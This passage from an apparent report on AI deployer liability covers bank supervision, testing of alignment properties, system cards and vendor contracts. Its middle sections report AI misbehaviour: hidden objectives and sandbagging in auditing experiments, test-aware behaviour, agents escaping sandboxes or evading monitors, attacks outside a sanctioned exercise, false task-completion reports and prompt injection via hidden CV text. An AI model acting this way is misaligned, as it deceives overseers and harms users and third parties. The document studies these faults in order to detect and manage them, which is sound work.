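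This weakens supervision's main advantage over liability, which is that it can prevent harm. Process and documentation are most of what an examiner can see before a model fails. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked the regulators to withdraw the limits on criticism for a similar reason, warning that the limits could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks. The regulators would reply that examiners had spent too much time on paperwork that made no bank safer.

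### What examiners ask about AI

Examiners have become more interested in AI, although their power to criticise has narrowed. By June 2026 they were asking about it in routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which cites Reuters. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks, citing six people familiar with the matter.

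In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence", following an executive order that adopted the term. The framework creates no new expectations for banks, and examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, but it does show what they may look for. Its main idea is that controls should be stronger where failure would do more harm, however sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

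The framework partly fills the gap that SR 26-2 left. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some of the older principles on validation and monitoring may still be instructive, but a bank may need to adapt them for models that vendors update continuously or that can answer the same question differently each time. Monitoring may cover average performance and also rare events that could cause material harm. Monitoring rare events matters for alignment properties because a chatbot that answers 99% of questions correctly can still mislead nearly every customer who is upset and wants agreement, if such customers are rare.

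State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published questions that examiners may ask about AI, documents they may request and tiers for ranking risk (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The material covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

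An examiner may start by asking where the firm uses AI. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026) calls this question "deceptively simple", and it is particularly hard to answer for a firm that buys its software. A vendor may have added a language model to a document system that a bank licensed years ago. An application vendor may not disclose which developer's model it uses. A bank that lists only the products it bought as AI products will give an incomplete answer.

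The proposed federal guidance could make this worse by letting banks leave clerical services out of their vendor inventories. Clerical software is where vendors are most likely to add a language model without telling the bank, so a state-chartered bank would be wise to keep those services in its inventory.

US insurance regulators, who also work mainly at state level, are testing their own questionnaire. The minutes and papers of a working group of state insurance commissioners record that twelve states have taken part in the pilot since March and have met almost weekly to compare results (NAIC, 2026).

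Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The argument is persuasive about methods, since a bank can inventory, test and monitor a chatbot much as it would any other purchase. It is less persuasive about enforcement, because an examiner who finds that a bank has done none of these things may now be unable to demand a change.

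### Binding rules in Britain and the European Union

Under the UK Financial Conduct Authority's binding rules, a firm that outsources an important function remains fully responsible for its regulatory obligations. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also expects banks to control important purchases from third parties that do not count as outsourcing. A bank therefore gains little by arguing that access to a model through an API is a product rather than an outsourced service, though a similar argument could defeat a patient's negligence claim under *Davie*.

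In Britain, each senior manager at a bank also has defined areas of responsibility. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can penalise the manager personally, but only if it shows that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system that a sister company had built, and a significant proportion of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed this supplier adequately. TSB had already paid £48.65 million in fines. An executive who relies on a vendor's assurances when approving a foundation model runs a similar risk, although the regulator would have to show what a reasonable executive would have checked.

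The PRA's principles on model risk, in effect since May 2024, apply mainly to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Their definition of a model includes methods that produce qualitative outputs, so it can cover a language model, and unlike SR 26-2, they make no exception for generative AI. A large British bank that buys a chatbot should therefore expect questions about validation that a large American bank might avoid.

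The European Union's main law here is the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. A firm that buys digital services remains fully responsible for complying with the Act and with financial law generally. It must keep a register of its contracts for such services. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm and its regulators rights to inspect the provider, and the firm must have a plan for leaving the provider. A German bank that used a foundation model to approve payments would have to obtain inspection rights from its vendor or find another. An American bank whose vendor refused those rights may decide that other factors make up for the refusal.

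The Act is mainly concerned with outages, cyberattacks and lost data. A model that is always available and well secured could meet most of its requirements even if the model's answers flattered every customer who asked about an investment.

### Singapore's proposals on AI

Singapore has addressed purchased AI more directly. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, reviewed several banks' practices and published its observations in December 2024. Banks that could not see inside a vendor's model were running their own extra tests, preparing for the model to fail or become unavailable, and rewriting contracts to require vendors to tell them when a product began to use AI. That contract term would help an American bank answer the state examiners' opening question.

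In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, expressly including generative AI and agents, which SR 26-2 leaves out. An institution would identify where it uses AI, keep an inventory, rank each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it, and apply controls in proportion. The proposal covers both third-party AI and AI that an institution builds itself. Guidelines in Singapore are not law, but the authority considers a firm's compliance with them when assessing the firm. The American agencies have said that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from their guidance.

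### Supervising the vendor directly

Asking every bank to examine the same few vendors is inefficient, and a vendor can refuse. Legislators have therefore given some regulators power over the vendors. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, American banking agencies can examine certain services that a company performs for a bank, including bookkeeping, statistical and similar work, as if the bank were performing them on its own premises. The agencies mostly use this power on large technology suppliers to banks. A model that scores loan applications might fall within the Act, but a developer that sells general access to its model through an API could dispute whether it performs a banking service. The National Credit Union Administration lost a similar power when a temporary law expired at the end of 2001.

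In September 2026 the agencies proposed guidance on core service providers, the companies that run the central systems in which banks record accounts and payments. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that, according to regulators, these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt banks' checks on them. Banks have bought from these companies for decades, under contracts written for banking. A foundation model developer has far more customers outside banking and less reason to adapt its terms for banks.

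The European Union's financial supervisory authorities designate technology providers that are critical to the financial sector, and one authority then oversees each provider. The overseer can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations. If a provider refuses to give information or allow an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A provider may decline a recommendation, but national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using the service.

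The authorities published their first list in November 2025, naming 19 providers. It included the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to foundation models, some of them trained within the same corporate groups. It left out OpenAI, Anthropic and every other company that mainly trains foundation models, so whether any model developer has been designated depends on what counts as one. The authorities chose the listed companies for their general importance as technology suppliers, and the oversight concerns security and continuity of service. An overseer might ask Google how a data centre failure would affect banks, but it has no clear mandate to ask whether Google's model tells customers what they want to hear.

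Britain has a similar regime, with rules in force since January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in that system. The Treasury had designated no suppliers by January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay and urged it to designate the most important AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Designation would not relieve a bank of its obligations. The regulators have told firms to keep doing their own checks on a designated supplier and not to treat designation as a mark of approval.

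## Which alignment properties a deployer can test and which only the developer can

A hospital that deploys a model has to break its duty of "reasonable care" into questions narrow enough to test, such as whether the model misses clots in the hospital's own scans, or whether it agrees with whatever the referring doctor suspected. The hospital can count missed clots better than any vendor because it has the scans and knows what later happened to the patients. Only the developer can check whether training rewarded the model for agreeing with doctors, because the hospital doesn't have the training records.

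### Seven properties and who can test them

The table divides seven properties in the same way. The duties in its last column are examples from earlier sections.

| Property | What the deployer can find out | What only the developer can find out | Duties it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the deployer's task | The error rate on its own past cases | Whether the training data contained similar cases | A hospital's duty to patients; a shop's duty not to give careless advice |
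| Equal treatment of groups | How the model scores its own applicants, group by group | Which training data or rewards produced a gap | Discrimination law |
| Flattery of users | Whether answers change when the user states a hope or opinion | Whether training rewarded agreement | A hospital's duty to patients; a bank's duty not to deceive customers |
| Obedience to the deployer's instructions over injected ones | Whether the model follows instructions planted in test documents | How it withstands attacks designed with knowledge of its internals | A bank's duty to protect customers' information |
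| Staying within granted authority | Whether an agent oversteps in a copy of the deployer's systems | How often it overstepped during training and in the developer's own use | A landlord's duty to keep a building safe; an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work |
| Truthful reports of its own actions | Whether its reports match the logs of the software it used | Whether its internal activity shows signs of deception | A landlord's duty to keep a building safe; a lender's duty to give accurate reasons |
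| Behaviour that appears only under rare conditions | What happens under the conditions it thinks to try | Clues in the weights and training records | Any of the above |

An application vendor that builds on another firm's API sees little more of the model than its customers do. It knows its own instructions to the model and its test results, but it cannot supply most of the evidence in the third column.

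Testing for accuracy and equal treatment is mainly the deployer's job. A developer can publish a model's score on general medical questions, but it cannot check how the model reads notes full of one hospital's abbreviations. General bias tests have a similar limit. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering before release to look for stereotypes in a model's answers, but an employer could not learn from a good score whether the model ranks women's CVs below men's. A vendor may have no right to its customers' applicant data, as in the Workday case, so an employer may be the only party able to make that comparison.

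A deployer can also test for flattery if it knows to look for it. The clinic from the first section could send the same question about antibiotics twice, once worded neutrally and once worded as if from a patient who hopes to stop taking them early, and compare the answers.

Deployers and developers both need to test for prompt injection, in which someone hides a command in material that the model will read. For example, a job applicant might add white text to a CV telling the model to rank it first. The employer can plant similar commands in test CVs and count how many succeed. But attackers change their methods when old ones fail, and a developer can pay specialists to keep attacking the model in ways that most employers would not think of.

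A deployer's best evidence about an agent's behavior is often in its ordinary software logs. The landlord whose agent marked a failed repair booking as done could have found the error by comparing the agent's reports with the booking system. The logs would not show whether the false report was a simple mistake or the result of training that rewarded the model for appearing to finish tasks. The cause makes no difference to the tenant who fell, but it affects whether the landlord can fix the problem by rewriting the agent's instructions.

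Deployers are least able to detect failures that occur only under rare conditions. In the third version of the earlier example, the imaging assistant missed a clot only when a certain scanner setting coincided with a certain style of note. A hospital could run thousands of tests without combining the two, and it needs more tests the rarer the fault is.

### What each level of access makes testable

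*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need access to a model's internals and information about how the developer built it, in addition to black-box testing. In black-box testing, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs without seeing the weights or training. Most outside audits of leading models relied on this method at the time. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it provides evidence about the system itself, not just its documentation.

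A tester who can see only inputs and outputs can discover the imaging assistant's sycophancy by comparing the reports it produces with and without the referring doctor's note, but only if someone suspects it.

Some developers' APIs also give the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) in its answer, though many do not. Suppose the assistant correctly reports a clot in both versions of the test, but the probability of "clot" drops from 97% to 62% when the note suggests a strained muscle. The reports are identical, but the doctor's guess has made the model less likely to give the right answer. Probabilities therefore let a tester find a weakness with fewer cases. They help less with models that reason at length before answering, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model states it.

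Access to internals means having the model's weights and being able to observe its internal activity as it processes a scan. API customers can do almost none of what this access allows. A researcher who has it can look for a pattern of activity that appears whenever the model defers to a doctor, strengthen or suppress it, and see how the reports change. The researcher can also retrain a copy of the model to draw out abilities or habits that ordinary questions miss.

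Training records may show where a behaviour came from and how often it occurred. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it had overlooked some transcripts, which contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as serious. A customer could not have run any of these searches, and the missed incident shows that a developer can overlook things in its own records.

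A model's written reasoning lies between its outputs and its internals. A deployer that can read it may learn, for example, that an applicant lost marks for a career break. But this evidence is getting weaker, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They report that several properties that make models possible to monitor are declining, some faster than they expected. One is models' need to write out difficult reasoning. According to a Chinese news summary of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about six minutes. Deciding to reject a job applicant takes far less reasoning than that, so the real basis for a rejection may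 never appear in the text.

Even specialist evaluators work with limited access. Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, the research organisation METR (2026) assessed its ability to do AI research, using ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and it could review and edit METR's summary before publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. A clinic or letting agency will normally get less access than either group of reviewers.

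### Looking for an objective that someone planted

The best evidence on the value of access comes from experiments in which researchers give a model a hidden objective and ask others to find it. Because the researchers know the objective, they can tell when an audit has failed.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe an early experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and then to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which had only API access, did not. One team's failure could have had other causes, but the result is what Casper and colleagues would have predicted.

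A second experiment that year concerned sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a test. The auditors could not identify the sandbagging models with black-box access alone. Deployers have less reason to worry about sandbagging, since they will probably find a model that hides its skill at a task unsuitable and not buy it. The experiment matters to them mainly because it shows that a model can give testers a convincing but false impression.

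In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the search thousands of times. They produced 56 altered versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, deferring to users who are wrong, or inventing citations. They taught the behaviours with either sample conversations that displayed them or documents that described them. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess.

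The investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table gives some of the results.

| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, including writing the model's standing instructions | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations from an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
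| Chat, plus adjustments to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper that chose the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper that made the model write the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that made the model continue plain text outside any conversation | 58.0% |

The three best methods did not use the model's internals. Tools that used them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on the models trained more strongly not to confess. The adjustment for honesty did worst because it led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator then wasted time on those faults.

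These results complicate the case that Casper and colleagues made in 2024, because access to internals helps only those who can use it well, and a small AI investigator often could not. Deployers are still not much better off. Many commercial APIs accept only ordinary chat messages, so a customer may be unable to use the three best methods and be limited to the one in the first row of the table. The hardest models had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On these, success averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

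The results for particular behaviours are more useful to a deployer than the averages. The investigator reliably found open flattery through ordinary chat, because the models flattered it too. It identified deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in 41 with summaries from the testing tool, which holds longer conversations. A clinic that tests its assistant with single questions could therefore miss this deference, which can lead a patient to stop her antibiotics early.

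Behaviour that depended on who was asking was even harder to detect. Some models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat, and no tool that used the models' internals helped. When a helper made some of these models write the user's messages, they invented users who mentioned working at Anthropic, so the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 runs out of 16. A deployer without that method would have to guess which users to imitate.

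A deployer has an easier task than the investigator in one respect, because it only has to find out whether the model harms people in its own use, not name every hidden tendency. An employer that uses a model to screen nurses' CVs can ignore the model's loyalty to a foreign government if that loyalty never affects how the model assesses a CV. However, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults planted by narrow training may be easier to find than faults that emerge from a model's training as a whole.

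### How much a clean test is worth

A model shows evaluation awareness when it classifies a situation as a test, correctly or not. This is a problem for every black-box test, because a model that behaves well only in those situations can pass the test and then misbehave with customers.

The latest models often consider whether they are being tested. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching.

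The 96% figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in 96% of runs, because a model can wonder whether a situation is real and still act as it otherwise would have. Anthropic uses a narrower measure, in which an AI investigator examines the model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports such signs in 43% of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for publishing little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An API customer cannot take the narrower measurement, because it requires access to the model's internals.

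A simple calculation shows why the missing information matters. Let *p* be the chance, before testing, that a model has a certain fault, and let *d* be the chance that a test reveals the fault if it is there. If a sound model always passes, the chance that a model has the fault despite a clean test is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose the clinic thinks there is a 20% chance that its assistant gives in to patients dangerously, and its test would detect this fault 90% of the time. After a clean result, the chance of a fault falls to about 2%. Now suppose a faulty assistant recognises the test half the time and gives correct advice whenever it does. The test then detects the fault only 45% of the time, and a clean result leaves a 12% chance that the assistant is faulty. If a faulty assistant always recognised the test, the chance would stay at 20% however many times the clinic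 ran it.

The published rates probably overstate the problem for routine work. A staged scenario in which an agent finds an unguarded password looks much more like a test than an ordinary CV does. An employer that replays real applications gives the model far fewer clues that it is being tested than a bank that invents a dramatic dispute to see how its chatbot reacts.

A model can also behave worse because it suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during an AISI cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that the model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.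 It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seemed to believe nothing was real.

A deployer should therefore give a failed test more weight than a passed one. If the landlord's agent approves work it had no authority to approve, the landlord should take the result seriously even if the agent might have inferred that the tenant was invented. The landlord learns less from perfect behavior by this agent than it would have from the same behavior by an older model whose reasoning rarely included the possibility of a test.

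An employer or a shop accused of carelessness can use clean test results to show that it took reasonable care. They are much less useful to a hospital with a non-delegable duty, which may be liable for the vendor's negligence even if it took care itself. A deployer may also find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected a model to behave differently in use than in tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes, and that some context-dependent faults are harder to find than it expects. A claimant's lawyer could quote that list against a deployer that relied on clean tests alone.

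### What a buyer can learn from a system card

In a system card, a developer describes how it tested a model and what faults it found. The card is often the only evidence a buyer has about the third column of the first table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers honesty, injected instructions, political bias, behaviour during training and what researchers found in the model's internals. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

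Some of the findings are specific enough to guide a deployer's own tests. Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, so a landlord considering the model could test how its agent handles a message from a builder who says the owner has already approved an extra £3,000 of work. Anthropic also found that the model was more willing than other recent Claude models to say things it knew to be false when instructed to, if it judged the harm to be low. A shop that puts an exaggerated sales claim in its instructions should expect the chatbot to repeat it. But the model was less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it had finished a task, the fault that led to the tenant's fall.

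System cards also show how much versions can differ. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, released in September, and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November. A company that rejected Mythos 5 for overstepping its authority would have had good reason to reconsider five months later. But if a vendor moved a company from a newer model to an older, cheaper one, the company could acquire a serious fault without changing anything else.

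The landlord cannot conclude from these results that an agent built on Mythos 5.2 would overstep in 3.1% of its repair jobs, because Anthropic chose the scenarios to provoke a particular failure. The landlord's agent would have different tools, such as a booking system and a payment account, and different opportunities to overstep. It might overstep far less often if its permissions are narrow, or more often if nobody has separated the account for repairs from the account for deposits.

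AISI's results for the same model show how much depends on the set-up. AISI told Mythos 5.2 to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked its actions. The model refused in 64% of runs. But in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts it did make succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Anthropic's 3.1% mainly measures how often the model oversteps, while AISI's 45% measures how well it avoids detection when told to overstep, so a buyer who saw only one of these numbers could badly misjudge the model.

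The tested version may also differ from the one on sale. AISI used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable, the version for general customers, has extra safeguards. Anthropic tests whichever of the two it thinks suits the question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports tests of coding and computer-using agents without the additional safeguards the company applies in production, so the results could make the product look riskier than it is. The safeguards can also change which model a customer is using. When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, Opus 5 answers instead, so a hospital laboratory could receive some of its answers from a model with a different system card.

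The deployer's instructions also affect how safely a model behaves. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its consumer website, the safety instructions the company adds there improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A deployer that buys access through the API writes its own instructions, so it cannot assume the same improvement.

Deployers also need to interpret very low failure rates with care. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At that rate, a bank whose agent produced two million outputs a month could see up to 200 such cases. The rate for the bank's customers could be higher or lower, though, because Anthropic's figure comes from the staff of an AI company, many of them writing software, and includes only the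 cases that the monitoring caught.

Buyers can also misread a system card's overall verdict. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.1 as low, but the rating covers catastrophic harm, not missed clots or unfair rankings. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews system cards, tentatively accepts the same rating for Mythos 5.2 but thinks the company's risk categories are largely a matter of impression. A hospital's risk committee should not copy that rating into its own assessment.

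A buyer should save a dated copy of the system card it relied on, because developers correct these cards after publication. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic fixed several errors, including charts that labeled Fable's results as Mythos's. If a patient later sues, the hospital will need to show what it had read when it chose the model. If an application vendor will not name the model in its product, the hospital cannot tell which card to read unless its contract gives it a right to know.

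## What a contract with the vendor can and cannot shift

A deployer can use its contract to obtain evidence that a system card leaves out and to recover some of its losses, but not as a defence against a claim by the injured person, who never signed it. In an English case from 1987, a plant-hire firm called Lohan supplied an excavator and its driver to a quarry company, and the driver negligently killed a man named Thompson. His widow recovered damages from Lohan, which then recovered the money from the quarry company because the hire terms made that company responsible for the driver's negligence.

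An English statute stops businesses from using a contract to exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury. The Court of Appeal held that this rule protects victims, so two companies could divide the cost of a death as they liked when the widow had already been paid. By the same reasoning, a vendor's contract can make a hospital bear the cost of the vendor's negligence, even if a patient dies.

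### Clauses that produce evidence

A deployer should ask the vendor for results from tests that match the deployer's own use, the version tested and a list of known faults. If the vendor of the imaging assistant had been required to disclose known faults, it would have had to warn the hospital that the assistant's reports tended to match the referring doctor's guess. A vendor may refuse to share bias tests that are legally privileged, as Workday's were. An employer can then ask the vendor to run an agreed test outside the privileged work, or to allow a trial on past applications before the employer commits to buy.

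Test results go out of date when the model changes. The contract should name the model and version behind the product, require notice before either changes, and let the deployer keep the old version long enough to repeat its tests. An application vendor can promise only as much notice as its model developer gives it, so the deployer should ask how much that is.

A hospital sees only the clots missed in its own patients, while the vendor may hear from every hospital that uses the product, so the contract can require the vendor to pass on reports of harmful errors within a few days. A definition of "incident" copied from a cybersecurity contract may cover only data breaches and outages, so the deployer should extend it to include wrong answers that could hurt someone.

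A right to inspect the model's internals or training records is harder to obtain, and a small clinic could make little use of it. The clinic would gain more from a promise of help after an injury. The vendor could agree to keep the relevant model version available, rerun the disputed input and answer an independent expert's questions.

Logs should record each input and output, along with the model version and settings. A deployer that uses an API directly can keep these logs itself, but one that buys a finished product may depend on the vendor for them. In England an injured adult normally has three years to sue. For a child the three years start at eighteen, so a school whose AI tutor talks to a ten-year-old might need the logs for eleven years.

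### Clauses that move money

An indemnity that covers only the vendor's negligence doesn't help the deployer when nobody was careless. The clause should cover injury, discrimination and any other harm the deployer expects to be liable for. It should also specify who controls the defence. The party paying the indemnity usually does, but a hospital may not want a software company to decide whether to settle with its patient.

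A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. If the cap applies to the indemnity, a promise to cover "all losses" covers them only up to the cap.

A vendor's promise to cover the deployer's losses doesn't help if the vendor cannot pay. A start-up with $300,000 in the bank might promise to cover $5 million of losses. The deployer can require the vendor to carry insurance and show the policy, and should read the exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies. The deployer's own policy may contain one too.

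### What three developers offer

Developers' standard terms contain few of these protections. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026 with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement and the cloud terms that Google (2026) filed on a British government marketplace. One entry comes from Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
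|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No warranty | The service will match its documentation, but no warranty that content is accurate | No warranty |
| Checking the model | The customer evaluates outputs and decides where people should review them | The customer evaluates outputs | The customer chooses safety settings and factuality tools (Gemini API) |
| Claims the developer will cover | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
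| Claims the customer must cover | Those related to its inputs or to prohibited uses | Those related to its applications, its content or use in breach of the agreement | Those arising from its applications, its data or prohibited uses |
| Cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Indemnities, fraud, liability that the law does not allow it to limit |

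OpenAI has since replaced its agreement. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*, which tracks the wording, reports that the January 2026 version keeps the 12-month cap.

None of the three indemnities covers a claim by a misdiagnosed patient or a rejected applicant, but the customer's indemnity may cover such a claim if the person sues the developer. Suppose a hospital builds a triage assistant on OpenAI's API and an injured patient sues OpenAI. The hospital may have to pay the damages OpenAI owes, because the claim is related to the hospital's application, and the cap does not limit that payment. Anthropic could make a similar demand, because under its terms the patient's notes are the hospital's inputs. The indemnity does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law, and the two sides could dispute whether that includes negligence.

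The terms provide little evidence about alignment. OpenAI promises audit reports no more than once a year, and these cover security. It also agrees to email customers about an update that materially reduces what the service can do, and a customer then has five business days to give notice that it will leave. An update that made the model more flattering might not count, since all its functions would still work. Google agrees to remain liable to the customer for any obligation it subcontracts, which is much like a non-delegable duty, but it has few obligations about the quality of a model's answers.

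Some terms also affect how the deployer may use the model. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and Google forbids the use of its Gemini API in clinical practice. If a hospital ignored these terms and a patient was harmed, the developer would have a strong argument that the hospital caused the harm. The *Service terms* also make customers responsible for what OpenAI's agents do for them and for providing suitable oversight. A landlord whose agent falsely closed a repair job could expect OpenAI to rely on that clause.

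Both Anthropic and Google accept signed amendments to these terms. A large bank may negotiate better ones, but a clinic that spends $400 a month probably cannot.

### A $2 million judgment

Suppose a court orders a deployer to pay an injured person $2 million. The deployer pays its vendor $150,000 a year, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at the previous 12 months' fees. The deployer can recover at most $150,000 from the vendor, so it bears the remaining $1.85 million, or 92.5% of the judgment. The table shows how the result changes with the contract's terms.

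| Limit on what the vendor pays | Most the deployer can recover | Left with the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months' fees, three months into the contract | $37,500 | $1,962,500 |
| 12 months' fees, after a full year | $150,000 | $1,850,000 |
| Five times the annual fee | $750,000 | $1,250,000 |
| No cap, but the vendor has only $1 million of insurance and no other assets | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

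The deployer is not guaranteed even the $150,000, because the cap only sets the most it can recover. Without an indemnity for injuries, the deployer must still show that the vendor broke the contract or is liable on some other ground. The vendor could also argue that money paid to an injured person is an indirect loss, and all three developers exclude liability for indirect losses.

### Contribution without an indemnity

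A deployer with no indemnity can still claim contribution from a vendor that is liable for the same damage. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, an English court divides the cost between them as it finds just and equitable, given each party's responsibility, and can order one of them to bear the whole sum.

A hospital that claims contribution from a model developer must prove that the developer was liable to the patient, usually in negligence. The patient may have sued the hospital to avoid proving this. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's doubt that foundation model developers usually owe patients a duty would weaken the hospital's claim against the developer as much as the patient's. If the hospital settles in good faith, it does not have to prove that it was liable, only that it would have been if the patient's allegations were true. It then has two years to bring its contribution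 claim.

Most American states also allow contribution. Some follow a uniform act under which the liable parties pay equal shares, and others divide the cost by fault. If a court in a state that divides by fault put 70% of the responsibility for the $2 million judgment on the developer, the company could recover $1.4 million. A company that was liable only because of its contractor's negligence can often recover the whole sum, even without an indemnity clause in the contract.

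A contract can take most of that away, and the 1978 Act expressly lets parties limit or exclude contribution. Anthropic's cap covers any damages related to its terms, including damages for negligence and strict product liability, so it could reduce the $1.4 million to $150,000. The cap in OpenAI's 2025 agreement applies to liability "under the Agreement", so a deployer could argue that contribution arises under the general law and falls outside the cap. A deployer that bought through an application vendor may be in a better position, because it may not have agreed to the developer's cap. That depends on whether the vendor's contract makes it accept the developer's terms.

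Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a cap on damages. English judges can reject one in a supplier's standard terms if it is unreasonable, but Anthropic's British customers agree to Irish law and arbitration in Dublin. Its American customers agree to California law, and in 2025 the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. Under that rule, a deployer might defeat the cap by proving that the developer deliberately hid a dangerous fault, but probably not by proving careless testing.

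### Limits on shifting the cost of discrimination

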